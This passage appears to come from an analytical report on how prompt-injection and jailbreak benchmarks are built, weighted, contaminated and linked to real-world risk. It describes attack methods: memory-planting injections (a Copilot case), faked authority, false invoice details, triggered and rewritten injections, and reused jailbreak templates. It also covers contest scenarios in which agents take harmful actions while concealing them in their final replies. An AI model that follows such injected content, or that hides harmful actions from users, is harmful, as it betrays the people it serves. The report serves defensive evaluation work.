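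An adaptive test gives this up. Each model faces attacks that nobody sent to the others, so its score partly measures the attacker. The results from *Adaptive Adversaries* show how much this can matter:

| Attacking model | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

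A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would find GPT-5.4 and Gemini equally secure. With only Gemini as the attacker, the tester would find Gemini far less secure than GPT-5.4 and Opus, which would tie. Each pairing of attacker and defender covers 105 battles, so some of these differences are due to chance. But across all defending models, Opus won 16.8% of its battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%. This threefold difference is larger than the twofold difference between the most and least resistant defending models.

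The software around the attacking model matters too. Jain and colleagues organised a public contest in which every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own program to attack or defend with it. Success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs and by 23.3 between attacking programs.

Using the same attacker for every target makes the test fairer but not completely fair, because that attacker may happen to be good at the tricks that work on one target. Attacking models also sometimes refuse to write attacks, which makes every target look safer than it would against a person. Testers can reduce both effects by pooling several attackers. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they used three times as many battles.

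Jain and colleagues turned successful adaptive attacks from 62 battles into a static set. When replayed, the attacks worked 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time against the other two. Gray Swan's reused contest attacks have the same bias towards the source model, but it is weaker. After leaving out the attacks that had originally beaten each model, the success rates were 2.7% for Opus, 7.3% for GPT-5.4 and 40.3% for Gemini.

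That is the same order as in the live battles, which suggests that a recorded set can rank models sensibly even when most of its attacks don't transfer. The evidence is thin, because there were only three models and each rate comes from a different mix of attacks. The low rates for Opus and GPT-5.4 also show a drawback of recorded attacks. Most attacks borrowed from other models fail against a strong model, which pushes the success rates back towards zero.

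### How a test ages

Static attack sets become less reliable over time, even if nobody cheats. Once a tester publishes a set, copies spread into papers, code repositories and blog posts, and from there into the training data of later models. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in benchmarks that test a different skill, finding flaws in software. A model trained on the published answers scores higher on those benchmarks without being any better at the task. In a test of resistance, a model trained on the published attacks may learn to recognise them, which lowers its attack success rate and makes it look more secure than it is.

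Some developers also train for the test on purpose. They may train on the attacks themselves or only on material in the same format. Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesize, without testing this, that learning how a benchmark is built could raise a model's score even if the model has never seen any of the items. If they are right, keeping the attacks out of the training data isn't enough. For example, a model might learn to always treat instructions in the middle of a simulated inbox as an attack, but still follow the same instructions in a spreadsheet.

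The third cause is patching. A company can add a filter that blocks the exact wording of a known attack without changing the model. If it does so partway through a round of testing, the models tested later face attacks their developers have already seen, unlike those tested early.

A patch protects users from the attack it blocks, so a lower score reflects some real protection, but that protection may not extend to other attacks. Jain and colleagues added a short passage to the defending models' instructions, telling them to distrust late additions that contradict the main text. In two scenarios where the attacker faked authority, attackers' wins fell from 13 and 10 of 45 battles to none. In the scenario with the previous user's password, attackers won 18 of 45 both before and after the change. On a benchmark containing only the first two scenarios, the passage would have reduced the attack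 success rate to zero.

Outdated tests can stay in use for a long time. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to collections of network data from the 1990s that researchers used to test intrusion detection systems. The data was obsolete within two years of release but stayed in use for more than a decade.

A tester can check whether a model has learned a particular set of attacks by comparing their success rate with that of new attacks of the same strength. Suppose published attacks succeed 2% of the time on a new model, and rewritten versions succeed 12% of the time. The rewritten versions might just be stronger, so the tester also runs both sets on an older model, released before the attacks were public. If the published attacks succeed 30% of the time on that model and the rewritten ones 31%, the two sets are about equally strong, and the new model has probably learned the published wording.

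Another check is to hide a canary, a unique string of characters, in the benchmark's files. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data must have included those files or copies of them. The model may still have trained on the attacks if it can't reproduce the string, because someone may have copied them without it.

### Held-back attacks

The obvious remedy is to keep the attacks secret. Jain and colleagues gave contestants ten scenarios for practice and used 21 others for scoring. A team that had tuned its program only to the practice scenarios would have done worse on the scored ones.

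Attacks are hard to keep secret when testing a commercial service, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. An agreement not to keep or use the test messages helps, but outsiders can't verify that the developer has honoured it. A cautious tester would treat each attack as leaked once it has been sent to a live service, and save some attacks for a single use.

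Secrecy also stops other researchers from checking the benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues could find harmless requests in a list of supposedly harmful ones only because its creators had published it. A reasonable compromise is to publish attacks when the tester retires them. Jain and colleagues have now released all 21 scenarios, so a developer can prepare for them. Knowing the scenarios would help a developer less than knowing a static set of attacks, because the attacking model writes new attacks every time, but the experiment with the added passage shows that it would still help.

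Keeping test attacks secret prevents developers from training on them, but it doesn't account for attackers who try something outside the test. Anthropic found that its coding agent's auto mode resisted every withheld scenario, but then an attack designed for it succeeded.

### Renewal and anchor items

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index. Statisticians update the basket of goods as people's shopping changes, and testers should likewise replace old attacks as new ones appear. They suggest running new rounds every few months, as some hacking competitions already do. Language models could write much of the new material, but a model that shares the target's blind spots may never produce the attacks that would work best.

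When a benchmark's attacks are replaced with new ones, it is hard to tell whether the models have improved or the new attacks are weaker, as with the two versions of MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time alongside a changing set. Educational testers do something similar with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both the old and the new exam and link the two sets of scores.

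For attacks, the link can use the strength and resistance scale from item response theory. Each edition's scale needs a zero point, which testers usually put at the average resistance of the models in that edition. Suppose the anchor attacks have an average strength of 0.8 in the old edition and 0.2 in the new one. The attacks are the same, so the average model must have become 0.6 units more resistant:

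shift = average anchor strength in old edition − average anchor strength in new edition = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The tester then adds 0.6 to every value in the new edition. A new model's resistance of 0.5 becomes 1.1 on the old scale, assuming a unit means the same in both editions. If another model scored 0.9 in the old edition, the tester can say that the new model is more resistant, although the two models faced mostly different attacks.

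Anchors are a weak point because they are the oldest attacks in the test, and so the most likely to have leaked. Suppose models have really improved by only 0.2, and the other 0.4 comes from developers training on the anchors. The link would then overstate every new model's resistance by 0.4 units. If only some anchors have leaked, they will have weakened much more than the rest, and the tester can drop them. But comparing anchors with one another won't reveal the leak if they have all leaked to the same extent.

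Testers can guard against this by using fixed models, as well as fixed attacks, as reference points. An open-weight model downloaded in 2024 can't have been trained on attacks written in 2026. If the old edition's attacks succeed against it 25% of the time and the new edition's succeed 40% of the time, the new attacks are stronger, at least against models of that kind. This works only with models that resist some attacks but not all. Commercial models are less suitable, because companies change and withdraw them.

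An adaptive benchmark also needs a fixed attacker, because if its attacking model improves between editions, every target will look less secure than before. A tester could keep one open-weight attacker unchanged and run the best current attacker beside it. Results from the fixed attacker would show whether the targets had improved, and results from the current one would show how well they resist today's attacks.

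## Which attacks and settings a benchmark covers

Updating a benchmark keeps its attacks current, but every new edition may leave out the same kinds of attack. To find these gaps, a tester chooses a threat taxonomy (a set of attack categories), assigns each test case to a category, and looks for categories with no test cases.

The tester of the invented email assistant could sort the attacks by where the instructions sit and when they take effect:

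| | Acts at once | Waits for a later event |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an email | 1,000 attempts | 0 |
| Attachment | 0 | 0 |
| Calendar invitation | 0 | 0 |

All 1,000 attempts fall in the same one of the six cells, and twenty more templates of the same kind would still leave the other five empty. But not every empty cell matters. If the assistant can't open attachments, the tester can ignore the attachment row.

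### Different taxonomies, different gaps

Surveys of the same field can disagree about where the gaps are. Li and colleagues sorted 40 agent-safety benchmarks into ten categories of risk and found that nine focus on risks from several agents working together, more than on any other category. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead sorted tests by where an attack enters the agent. They found many benchmarks for attacks through users' requests and tool results, but very few for attacks through messages between agents.

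Both can be right, because a test of whether agents collude to fix prices counts towards the first survey's nine but doesn't measure whether an agent resists a malicious message from another agent.

Apparent coverage also depends on how finely a taxonomy divides the attacks. Li and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a single category, which looks reasonably well covered because five benchmarks are devoted to it. If that category were split into twenty kinds of attack, all five benchmarks might turn out to test the same three.

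### AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench

Three of those five benchmarks come up again and again in research on injections.

AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, and plants the attacker's instructions in the output of the agent's tools. A program then checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether money has moved, and whether the agent finished the user's task. The benchmark has 97 tasks and, according to Li and colleagues, 629 security test cases.

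InjecAgent has 1,054 cases built from 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, apparently by pairing every user tool with every attacker tool (17 × 62 = 1,054). A program records whether the agent calls the attacker's tool, but not whether the agent completes the user's task.

Agent Security Bench covers more kinds of attack than the other two benchmarks. It has 16, including attacks on the agent's memory and planning, and tests them in ten scenarios with more than 400 tools.

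*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these three with two older benchmarks and finds that all five use template attacks. As in the email test, the designers wrote general wording and inserted each goal into it, without fitting the attack to the agent's task. Three of the five, including InjecAgent, test only a single exchange. The paper's literature search ended in October 2025, so the comparison leaves out Gray Swan's benchmark, whose attacks people wrote for particular scenarios.

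Pairing tasks with goals quickly produces many test cases. AgentDojo's office section, for example, now has 560, made by pairing 40 tasks with 14 goals each. An agent that recognises the template's wording will probably resist most of them for the same reason.

### Nine ways in which injections differ

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, offer a much finer taxonomy of indirect prompt injection. The researchers, from Microsoft and two universities, describe each attack along nine dimensions with two categories each:

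| What varies | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One the system distrusts | One the system trusts |
| Number of parts | One | Several that work together |
| Visibility | The user can see it | The user can't see it |
| Wording | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translating |
| Trigger | None | Acts only if a condition holds |
| Agent's memory and settings | No lasting change | Lasting change |
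| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the details or the answer |
| User's task | The attack disrupts it | The attack lets the agent finish it |

They include a dimension only if it changes what a defence has to do. For instance, a filter that reads documents one at a time may miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately. Once an attack has planted a rule in the agent's memory, deleting the email that carried it no longer stops the attack.

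Several dimensions depend on the user and the system as well as the attack. For example, a document might tell the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has followed an injected instruction if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

Real attacks combine these categories. In one of the six published cases that Chang and colleagues examined, a user asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an ordinary-looking document. Copilot wrote the summary and asked whether it was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot saved a malicious instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations. A test that stopped after the summary would have recorded no harm.

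The researchers then labelled the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, Gray Swan's benchmark, LLMail-Inject, and newer ones built to study attacks on memory, attacks in several parts, and attacks from trusted sources. Most benchmarks concentrate on one kind of attack, a single visible, readable instruction that has no trigger and does not affect the agent's memory. The rarer kinds appear mainly in the benchmarks designed for them.

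Nine dimensions with two categories each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, too many to check in full, so Chang and colleagues looked at pairs of dimensions. There are 36 such pairs, each with four combinations of categories, or 144 combinations in all. Of these, 19 were not covered by any benchmark. The gaps were concentrated among the 36 combinations of two categories from the table's last column, where 15 were uncovered, compared with 4 of the other 108.

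Some gaps would be easy to fill, since a tester can encode an existing attack in a few seconds. Attacks on memory are harder to test because they require an agent with memory and a second session in which to see the effect.

The figure of 19 is approximate, partly because of how the researchers assigned the labels. They labelled LLMail-Inject's four scenarios rather than its 208,095 different emails, so any unusual attacks among the emails wouldn't count. AgentDojo and Gray Swan's benchmark don't state which sources the agent trusts, so some apparent gaps may only reflect missing information. The nine also exclude InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and Agent Security Bench's attacks on memory might fill one or two cells.

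The labels also involve judgement. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but someone who called both "travel" would put some attacks in a different category. The nine dimensions also don't cover everything. The researchers suggest that tests of agents that read images might need another dimension for the medium, and that tests of systems with several agents might need one for how an injection spreads.

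The other 125 pairs may not be well tested, because a single case is enough to fill a cell. Six suitably chosen attacks could fill all 144 cells and still leave 506 of the 512 full combinations untried.

### When a filled cell holds only weak attacks

A coverage table counts attacks without measuring their strength. For example, AgentDojo's static attacks and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks could belong in the same cells, but against the defence MetaSecAlign the static attacks almost always failed and the adaptive ones almost always succeeded. Weak attacks are also one reason a simple filter could get a perfect score on AgentDojo.

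The tasks can be too easy as well. In the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared, the user's request usually specifies what the agent should do, so a defence can ignore any instructions or conditions in the material the agent reads with little loss in task performance. But real users ask for things like "check the invoice and pay it if it's overdue". An attacker can exploit that request by putting a false due date on the invoice, without giving the agent any instructions.

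Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five kinds of task in which the agent must act on what it finds. They tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. Two of the strongest, Progent and MELON, stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch the agent to a different tool. They were far less effective against attacks that changed a detail such as an account number, or misled the agent about the facts. Progent also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to below 30%. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the rates may be different today, but a defence that checks only which tool the agent uses would miss attacks that leave the choice of tool unchanged, whatever the model.

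Chang and colleagues tried to reach untested cells by rewriting existing attacks. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office section, none of which worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They then had another model rewrite each one so that it had a trigger, stuck to the user's topic, and changed only the details of an action or answer. These are the results for Luna alone and with four added defences:

| Defence added | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
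|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.5% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 0% | 2.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 20% |
| A small trained filter | 0% | 7.5% |
| A language model that removes injections | 0% | 7.5% |

The original cases would have given all five set-ups the same perfect score. The rewritten cases also showed differences in usefulness. Attacks succeeded equally often against the small filter and the language model, but the agent completed only 40% of users' tasks with the filter, compared with 90% with the language model.

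With 40 cases, 17.5% is seven successes and 20% is eight, a difference too small to show that MELON made things worse. The rewritten attacks may have done better because they belong to different categories from the originals, or because a capable model tailored each one to its task and was allowed to alter the user's request. Separating these explanations would require having the same model rewrite the original attacks without changing their category.

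### Simulated settings and limited tools

A benchmark can cover many attacks and still test them in only one kind of setting. Of the 40 benchmarks Li and colleagues catalogued, 34 run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with artificial or restricted tools. Four run real software inside an isolated container, one uses a language model to simulate the tools, and one uses live systems. In 26 of the 40, the agent has only a fixed, limited set of tools.

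An attacker can do only what the agent's tools allow, so a benchmark with limited tools can hide a weakness that would matter if the same model were used as a coding agent.

Li and colleagues argue that realistic settings produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. They point to OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks, even when the user asked for nothing harmful. In ToolEmu, which simulates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much the setting matters, because the benchmarks used different tasks, models and judges, and the ToolEmu figure is only for the best agent. A fairer experiment would run the same tasks and attacks in both settings.

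### How far agent-safety rankings agree

If two benchmarks cover the same threat well, they should rank models similarly. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks to see how far the rankings agreed. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test injections, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. Here are six of the 12 models, with higher figures meaning less safe:

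| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no overall agreement. W was 0.10, and random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety ranking.

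This is weaker evidence against convergent validity than it seems, because the four benchmarks measure three different things. A model can refuse harmful requests and still follow injected instructions. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent are meant to measure the same thing, and ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so we can't tell whether the two benchmarks would rank those ten in the same order.

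The AgentDojo column is also suspicious. It implies that injections worked every time on three leading models but only 40% of the time on Grok 4.20. Yet the same three models resisted all 50 of InjecAgent's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 of the AgentDojo cases that Chang and colleagues gave it. Li and colleagues calculated the column as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score counted successful attacks instead of failed ones, the column would show how often injections failed.

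They explain the figures differently, saying that very capable agents follow every instruction, including injected ones. They add that the rankings were consistent across most of AgentDojo's sections, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the column were reversed in every section.

The study's main result depends on the direction of the AgentDojo column. Recalculating W from the published table, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19 for the 11 models with complete results. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56, which would be unlikely by chance. Llama 4 Maverick, which isn't in that calculation, would still look inconsistent, with attacks succeeding 8% of the time on AgentDojo and 42% on InjecAgent. Until someone checks the original records, the study is poor evidence either way about whether injection benchmarks agree.

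### Comparing a system with itself under attack

MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark avoids some of these problems by comparing each system with itself. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5, which starts with prompts from an existing safety benchmark. The prompts are sorted into hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and weapons of mass destruction, and some imitate a naive user while others imitate a knowledgeable one. Testers send each prompt with and without jailbreaks, and the same judge assesses both sets of replies. The difference between the two results is called the Resilience Gap.

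The underlying requests are the same both times, so an easy or badly worded list affects both scores. Breaking the gap down by hazard also shows where a system's protection depends on people asking plainly.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives results for 39 text systems and five that also take images. Jailbreaks lowered the share of safe replies by an average of 25.27 percentage points for the image systems and about 20 for the text systems. Thirty-five of the 39 text systems dropped at least one safety grade.

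Goel and colleagues call version 0.5 of their benchmark a draft meant to test the method. It covers only open-weight models, and the results leave out their names, so readers can't use it to choose a product. The safety benchmark behind the text version uses single exchanges in English, and the image version covers fewer hazards and attacks than the text version. All the jailbreaks are public, which suits a threat model in which attackers copy what they find online.

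The prompts come from the safety benchmark's practice set, which developers can use while building their systems, rather than from its secret official set. A developer who tuned a model on the plain prompts would raise its score on them. If the tuning didn't help against the jailbroken versions, the Resilience Gap would grow even though the model was no weaker than before.

MLCommons also found that the same tactic worked much better against some systems than others. A system's average score therefore depends on how many of the test's prompts use each tactic.

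### How weights change a ranking

Suppose attacks come in two families, A and B. Against model X, A succeeds 2% of the time and B 20%. Against model Y, A succeeds 10% of the time and B 5%. If w is the share of attacks that belong to family A, the overall success rate is:

overall rate = w × (rate for A) + (1 − w) × (rate for B)

| Share of attacks from A | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 7.5% |
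| 65% | 8.3% | 8.25% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 9% |

Y looks safer with equal weights, but X looks safer if A makes up 80% of attacks. The ranking reverses when A's share is about 65%. The tester needs to know how often attackers use A, because a better judge or more attempts wouldn't show whether its real share is above or below that point.

In many benchmarks, these weights are accidental. The version of AgentDojo that Chang and colleagues labelled has 949 pairings of task and goal, and 560 of them are in the office section. Averaging over all the pairings therefore gives office work 59% of the weight. Li and colleagues instead averaged within each section first, so every section counted equally. Either method is acceptable, but a bank should care mostly about the banking section, which has only 15% of the pairings.

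Attackers also react to the weaknesses they find. An attacker who knew these success rates would use only B against X and succeed 20% of the time, but would succeed at most 10% of the time against Y. So even if A makes up 80% of attacks today, Y may be the safer choice against an attacker who studies the target first.

Breaches also differ in severity. An average that counts a needless notification the same as a stolen payment won't help a company decide what to fix. Only two of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey account for severity.

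### Attacks that separate models and attacks that represent threats

Testers may need quite different attacks to rank models than to estimate risk. Attacks help rank models only if they work on some and fail on others, whereas estimating risk requires attacks like the ones people will face.

InjecAgent comes with ordinary attacks and an enhanced version with stronger wording. Li and colleagues used the enhanced attacks to rank the models because the ordinary ones hardly ever worked on most of them. This was sensible for their purpose, but the resulting rates describe attackers who use the stronger wording. Even the enhanced attacks couldn't separate most of the models.

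A worse consequence of choosing attacks only because they separate models is that a tester might drop an attack that works on every model. Such an attack doesn't help rank the models, but it's the one users most need to know about. The tester might also drop an attack that every model resists. If that attack is common, a buyer would want to know that the models resist it, and a developer would want to notice if a later version didn't.

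A tester can often both rank models well and estimate a realistic success rate by running extra informative attacks, then weighting the results by how common each kind of attack is. For example, if 90% of malicious emails are crude and work 0.1% of the time, while 10% are tailored to the victim and work 10% of the time, the true overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

If the tester sends 1,000 emails in these proportions, only 100 will be tailored, too few to compare models well. If the tester sends 500 of each kind, the plain average will be about 5%, nearly five times too high, but weighting the two results by 90% and 10% corrects it to 1.09%. The even split also gives a smaller margin of error, about 0.36 percentage points instead of 0.62. Matching that margin with the natural proportions would take about 2,900 emails.

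This works only if the tester knows the proportions, and nobody has good figures for attacks on AI models. If tailored emails made up 20% of the total instead of 10%, the overall rate would nearly double to 2.08%, while the separate rates of 0.1% and 10% would stay the same.

### Reporting a profile

This is the main reason to publish a profile that gives a separate success rate for each kind of attack and setting. Readers can then weight the rates to fit their own situation. A profile also shows differences that an average would hide. For example, FAR.AI found much better protection in biology than in other domains.

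Chang and colleagues ask benchmark designers to state which categories and combinations they test, which they left out on purpose, and which they couldn't determine. They ask the makers of defences to do the same, and companies to describe their own risks in those terms. A company whose assistant keeps a long-term memory could then see whether a defence had been tested against attacks on memory.

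Profiles have drawbacks. Many buyers want one number, and a developer can advertise the best score in a profile and ignore the rest. Each score is also based on fewer cases. If a tester splits 1,000 cases evenly into 20 categories, each gets 50, and a category with no breaches could still have a true attack success rate of almost 6%. As on a leaderboard, someone who compares two models in all 20 categories will probably find a difference that is due to chance.

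It therefore makes sense to use a few broad categories from the threat model and to state the number of cases in each. If the tester also publishes an overall rate, they should show the weights beside it so that readers who disagree can change them. Categories without cases should be listed too. In the email test, attachments and calendar invitations should be marked "not tested", because a reader could easily take a missing line or a zero to mean that the assistant had resisted those attacks.

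## From a benchmark score to risk in use

Even a full profile only tells a company how often attacks work in a test. To estimate the harm they will do in use, the company also needs to know how many attacks to expect and what each breach would cost. Over a year, the expected harm is:

expected harm = N × r × p × d × L

- N is the number of attacks people attempt.
- r is the chance that an attack reaches the model, for example by getting past a spam filter.
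- p is the chance that an attack which reaches the model breaches it.
- d is the chance that the remaining defences, such as a request for confirmation, fail to stop a breach from doing damage.
- L is the average damage when they fail.

Testing a model on its own estimates p. Testing the whole product can estimate r, p and d together, if the tester sends attacks from outside and counts only those that would do damage. Neither test can estimate N, which depends on attackers, or L, which depends on what the system can reach.

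Some published ASRs combine two of these factors. In most scenarios of Gray Swan's contest, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the agent's final message from revealing it. Dziemian and colleagues report the two rates separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message didn't reveal the action in about 53% of those, so its ASR was 0.16 × 0.53, or 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second rate was only 23.7%, so its ASR of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If an assistant can take irreversible actions, such as emailing a stranger, 2% is the better estimate of p, because a warning in the final message comes too late.

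### A lower success rate with more at stake

Suppose a company is choosing between two email assistants. Assistant A can pay invoices and forward mail without asking, but a monitor stops half of all breaches before they do damage. Assistant B can only send replies that the user has approved, and users approve one malicious reply in five.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails a year (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
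| Chance of reaching the model (r) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a breach (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that other defences fail (d) | 50% | 20% |
| Average damage (L) | $5,000 | $500 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $20,000 |

Attackers breach A's model 40 times a year and B's 200 times, yet the breaches of A cost the company five times as much in total. If the company gave A the same permissions and approval step as B, the expected harm from A would drop to $4,000. The company can therefore use the ASR to choose the better model for a given job, but not to determine which of two differently configured products is safer.

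The number of malicious emails, N, is the hardest figure to estimate. It doesn't affect the comparison if both assistants would receive the same emails, because doubling N doubles both totals. But the company needs an estimate of N to decide whether the risk is acceptable at all.

### Attackers repeat what works

The table treats p as fixed, but attackers who find an attack that works will use it again. In Gray Swan's contest, one contestant made small changes to a single template and got 63 successful attacks. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

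Suppose someone finds an email that breaches assistant A 60% of the time, and half of all attackers copy it. The average chance of a breach rises from 2% to 31%, and the expected harm rises from $100,000 to $1.55 million a year. If the developer blocks the email after two weeks, the chance of a breach averages only about 3.1% over the year, and the expected harm is about $156,000. How quickly a developer blocks a known attack can therefore matter as much as the ASR, but benchmarks rarely measure that speed. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that the same attack worked, unchanged, on many different requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model is open-weight, so its developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

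Dziemian and colleagues call their contest's success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But the rates average over all attempts, including clumsy ones. When Gray Swan reran only attacks that had succeeded before, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% instead of 8.5%. An attacker who knows less than the contestants but sends only proven attacks might therefore succeed more often than the contest rates.

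### Moving to the weakest model

Attackers can also switch models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole market depends heavily on the weakest frontier models they can reach. If that's right, society's risk from misuse depends very little on the average attack success rate across models or on improvements to the model that is already the most secure.

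The argument works best when the models are equally capable. When they aren't, an attacker has to weigh how easy a model is to break against how much it can help. Here is an invented example, with usefulness on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Usefulness to the attacker | Chance of breaking it | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Weak safeguards | 90 | 90% | 81 |
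| Open-weight | 60 | 100% | 60 |

The attacker picks the model with weak safeguards. If that model's developer cuts the chance of breaking it to 5%, the attacker switches to the open-weight model, and the expected help falls by only about a quarter, from 81 to 60. But if the task is too difficult for a model with a usefulness of 60 to help at all, the same improvement cuts the expected help from 81 to 5.

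So the model with the weakest safeguards sets the level of risk only among models that are capable enough for the task. FAR.AI's wording allows for this by referring to frontier models. But its leaderboard covers only closed models, and open-weight models may have the weakest safeguards. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Gleave, FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Gleave says that if all US developers adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

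Better safeguards on Grok or Gemini would therefore prevent more misuse the further open-weight models lag behind those two in capability. The gap at the top was small in F5 Labs' August ranking, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 came fourth of 31 for capability. But the gap could still be large for the most dangerous tasks, since a general ranking may not reflect performance on them.

FAR.AI gives no data on how often attackers switch models. Switching also takes effort, since each new model may need a different jailbreak, and FAR.AI accepts that an attacker who keeps trying may give up or attract attention. Determined attackers probably do switch, but many casual ones may not bother.

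The argument also doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, because the victim chooses the model. A company that picks a resistant assistant protects its own mail even if every competitor's assistant is easy to fool. Attackers might move on to those competitors, in which case the total harm wouldn't fall by much.

### Whether scores predict anything outside the test

No published study seems to link models' scores on a security benchmark to the rate of real incidents. The closest evidence comes from comparing one test with another.

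Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the scores with results from other tests. One of those other tests sent each model 50 forbidden requests in three published jailbreak templates. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with resistance to the jailbreaks, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. For the injection benchmark InjecAgent, the correlation was only 0.21, too low to rule out chance.

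The 0.72 is encouraging, but some agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers allow for similarities between models from the same developer. Two models couldn't complete AgentHarm, and if both had scored as very safe on it, the interval would have included zero. The researchers also say that none of their outside tests estimates harm in deployment.

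Their results show how easily a small study can go wrong. The correlation between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Anyone who checks a benchmark against real incidents will need far more than seven models.

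Comparisons with expert red teaming give mixed results. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues found that the success rate of a cheap random search predicted that of expert attacks very well, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain. However, the expert built attacks from the same toolkit as the random search, and both models were easy to break.

For stronger models, a good result has been a poor predictor of whether experts can break the model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI's experts broke it. Davies says his team at UK AISI has jailbroken every model it has tried to test.

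Rewards for reporting jailbreaks could provide better data, but developers run their programmes too differently for their data to be compared. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Each developer also grades severity by its own rules. Gleave said in the interview that one developer may treat a jailbreak as a top priority while another says it is "not on our roadmap". A low count of reported jailbreaks may therefore just mean that the developer doesn't accept reports.

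Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade all jailbreak reports by one standard and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Researchers could then check whether models with better benchmark scores also had fewer severe jailbreaks, although more people would still look for jailbreaks in popular models.

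A study of actual incidents would be harder. Suppose two assistants face equal numbers of attacks and one suffers incidents twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 70 recorded incidents in total. Companies with good monitoring also notice more of their breaches, so a well-protected system could appear to have more incidents than a neglected one. Researchers would have to compare companies that monitor equally well and give their assistants similar permissions.

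### Attacks on real products

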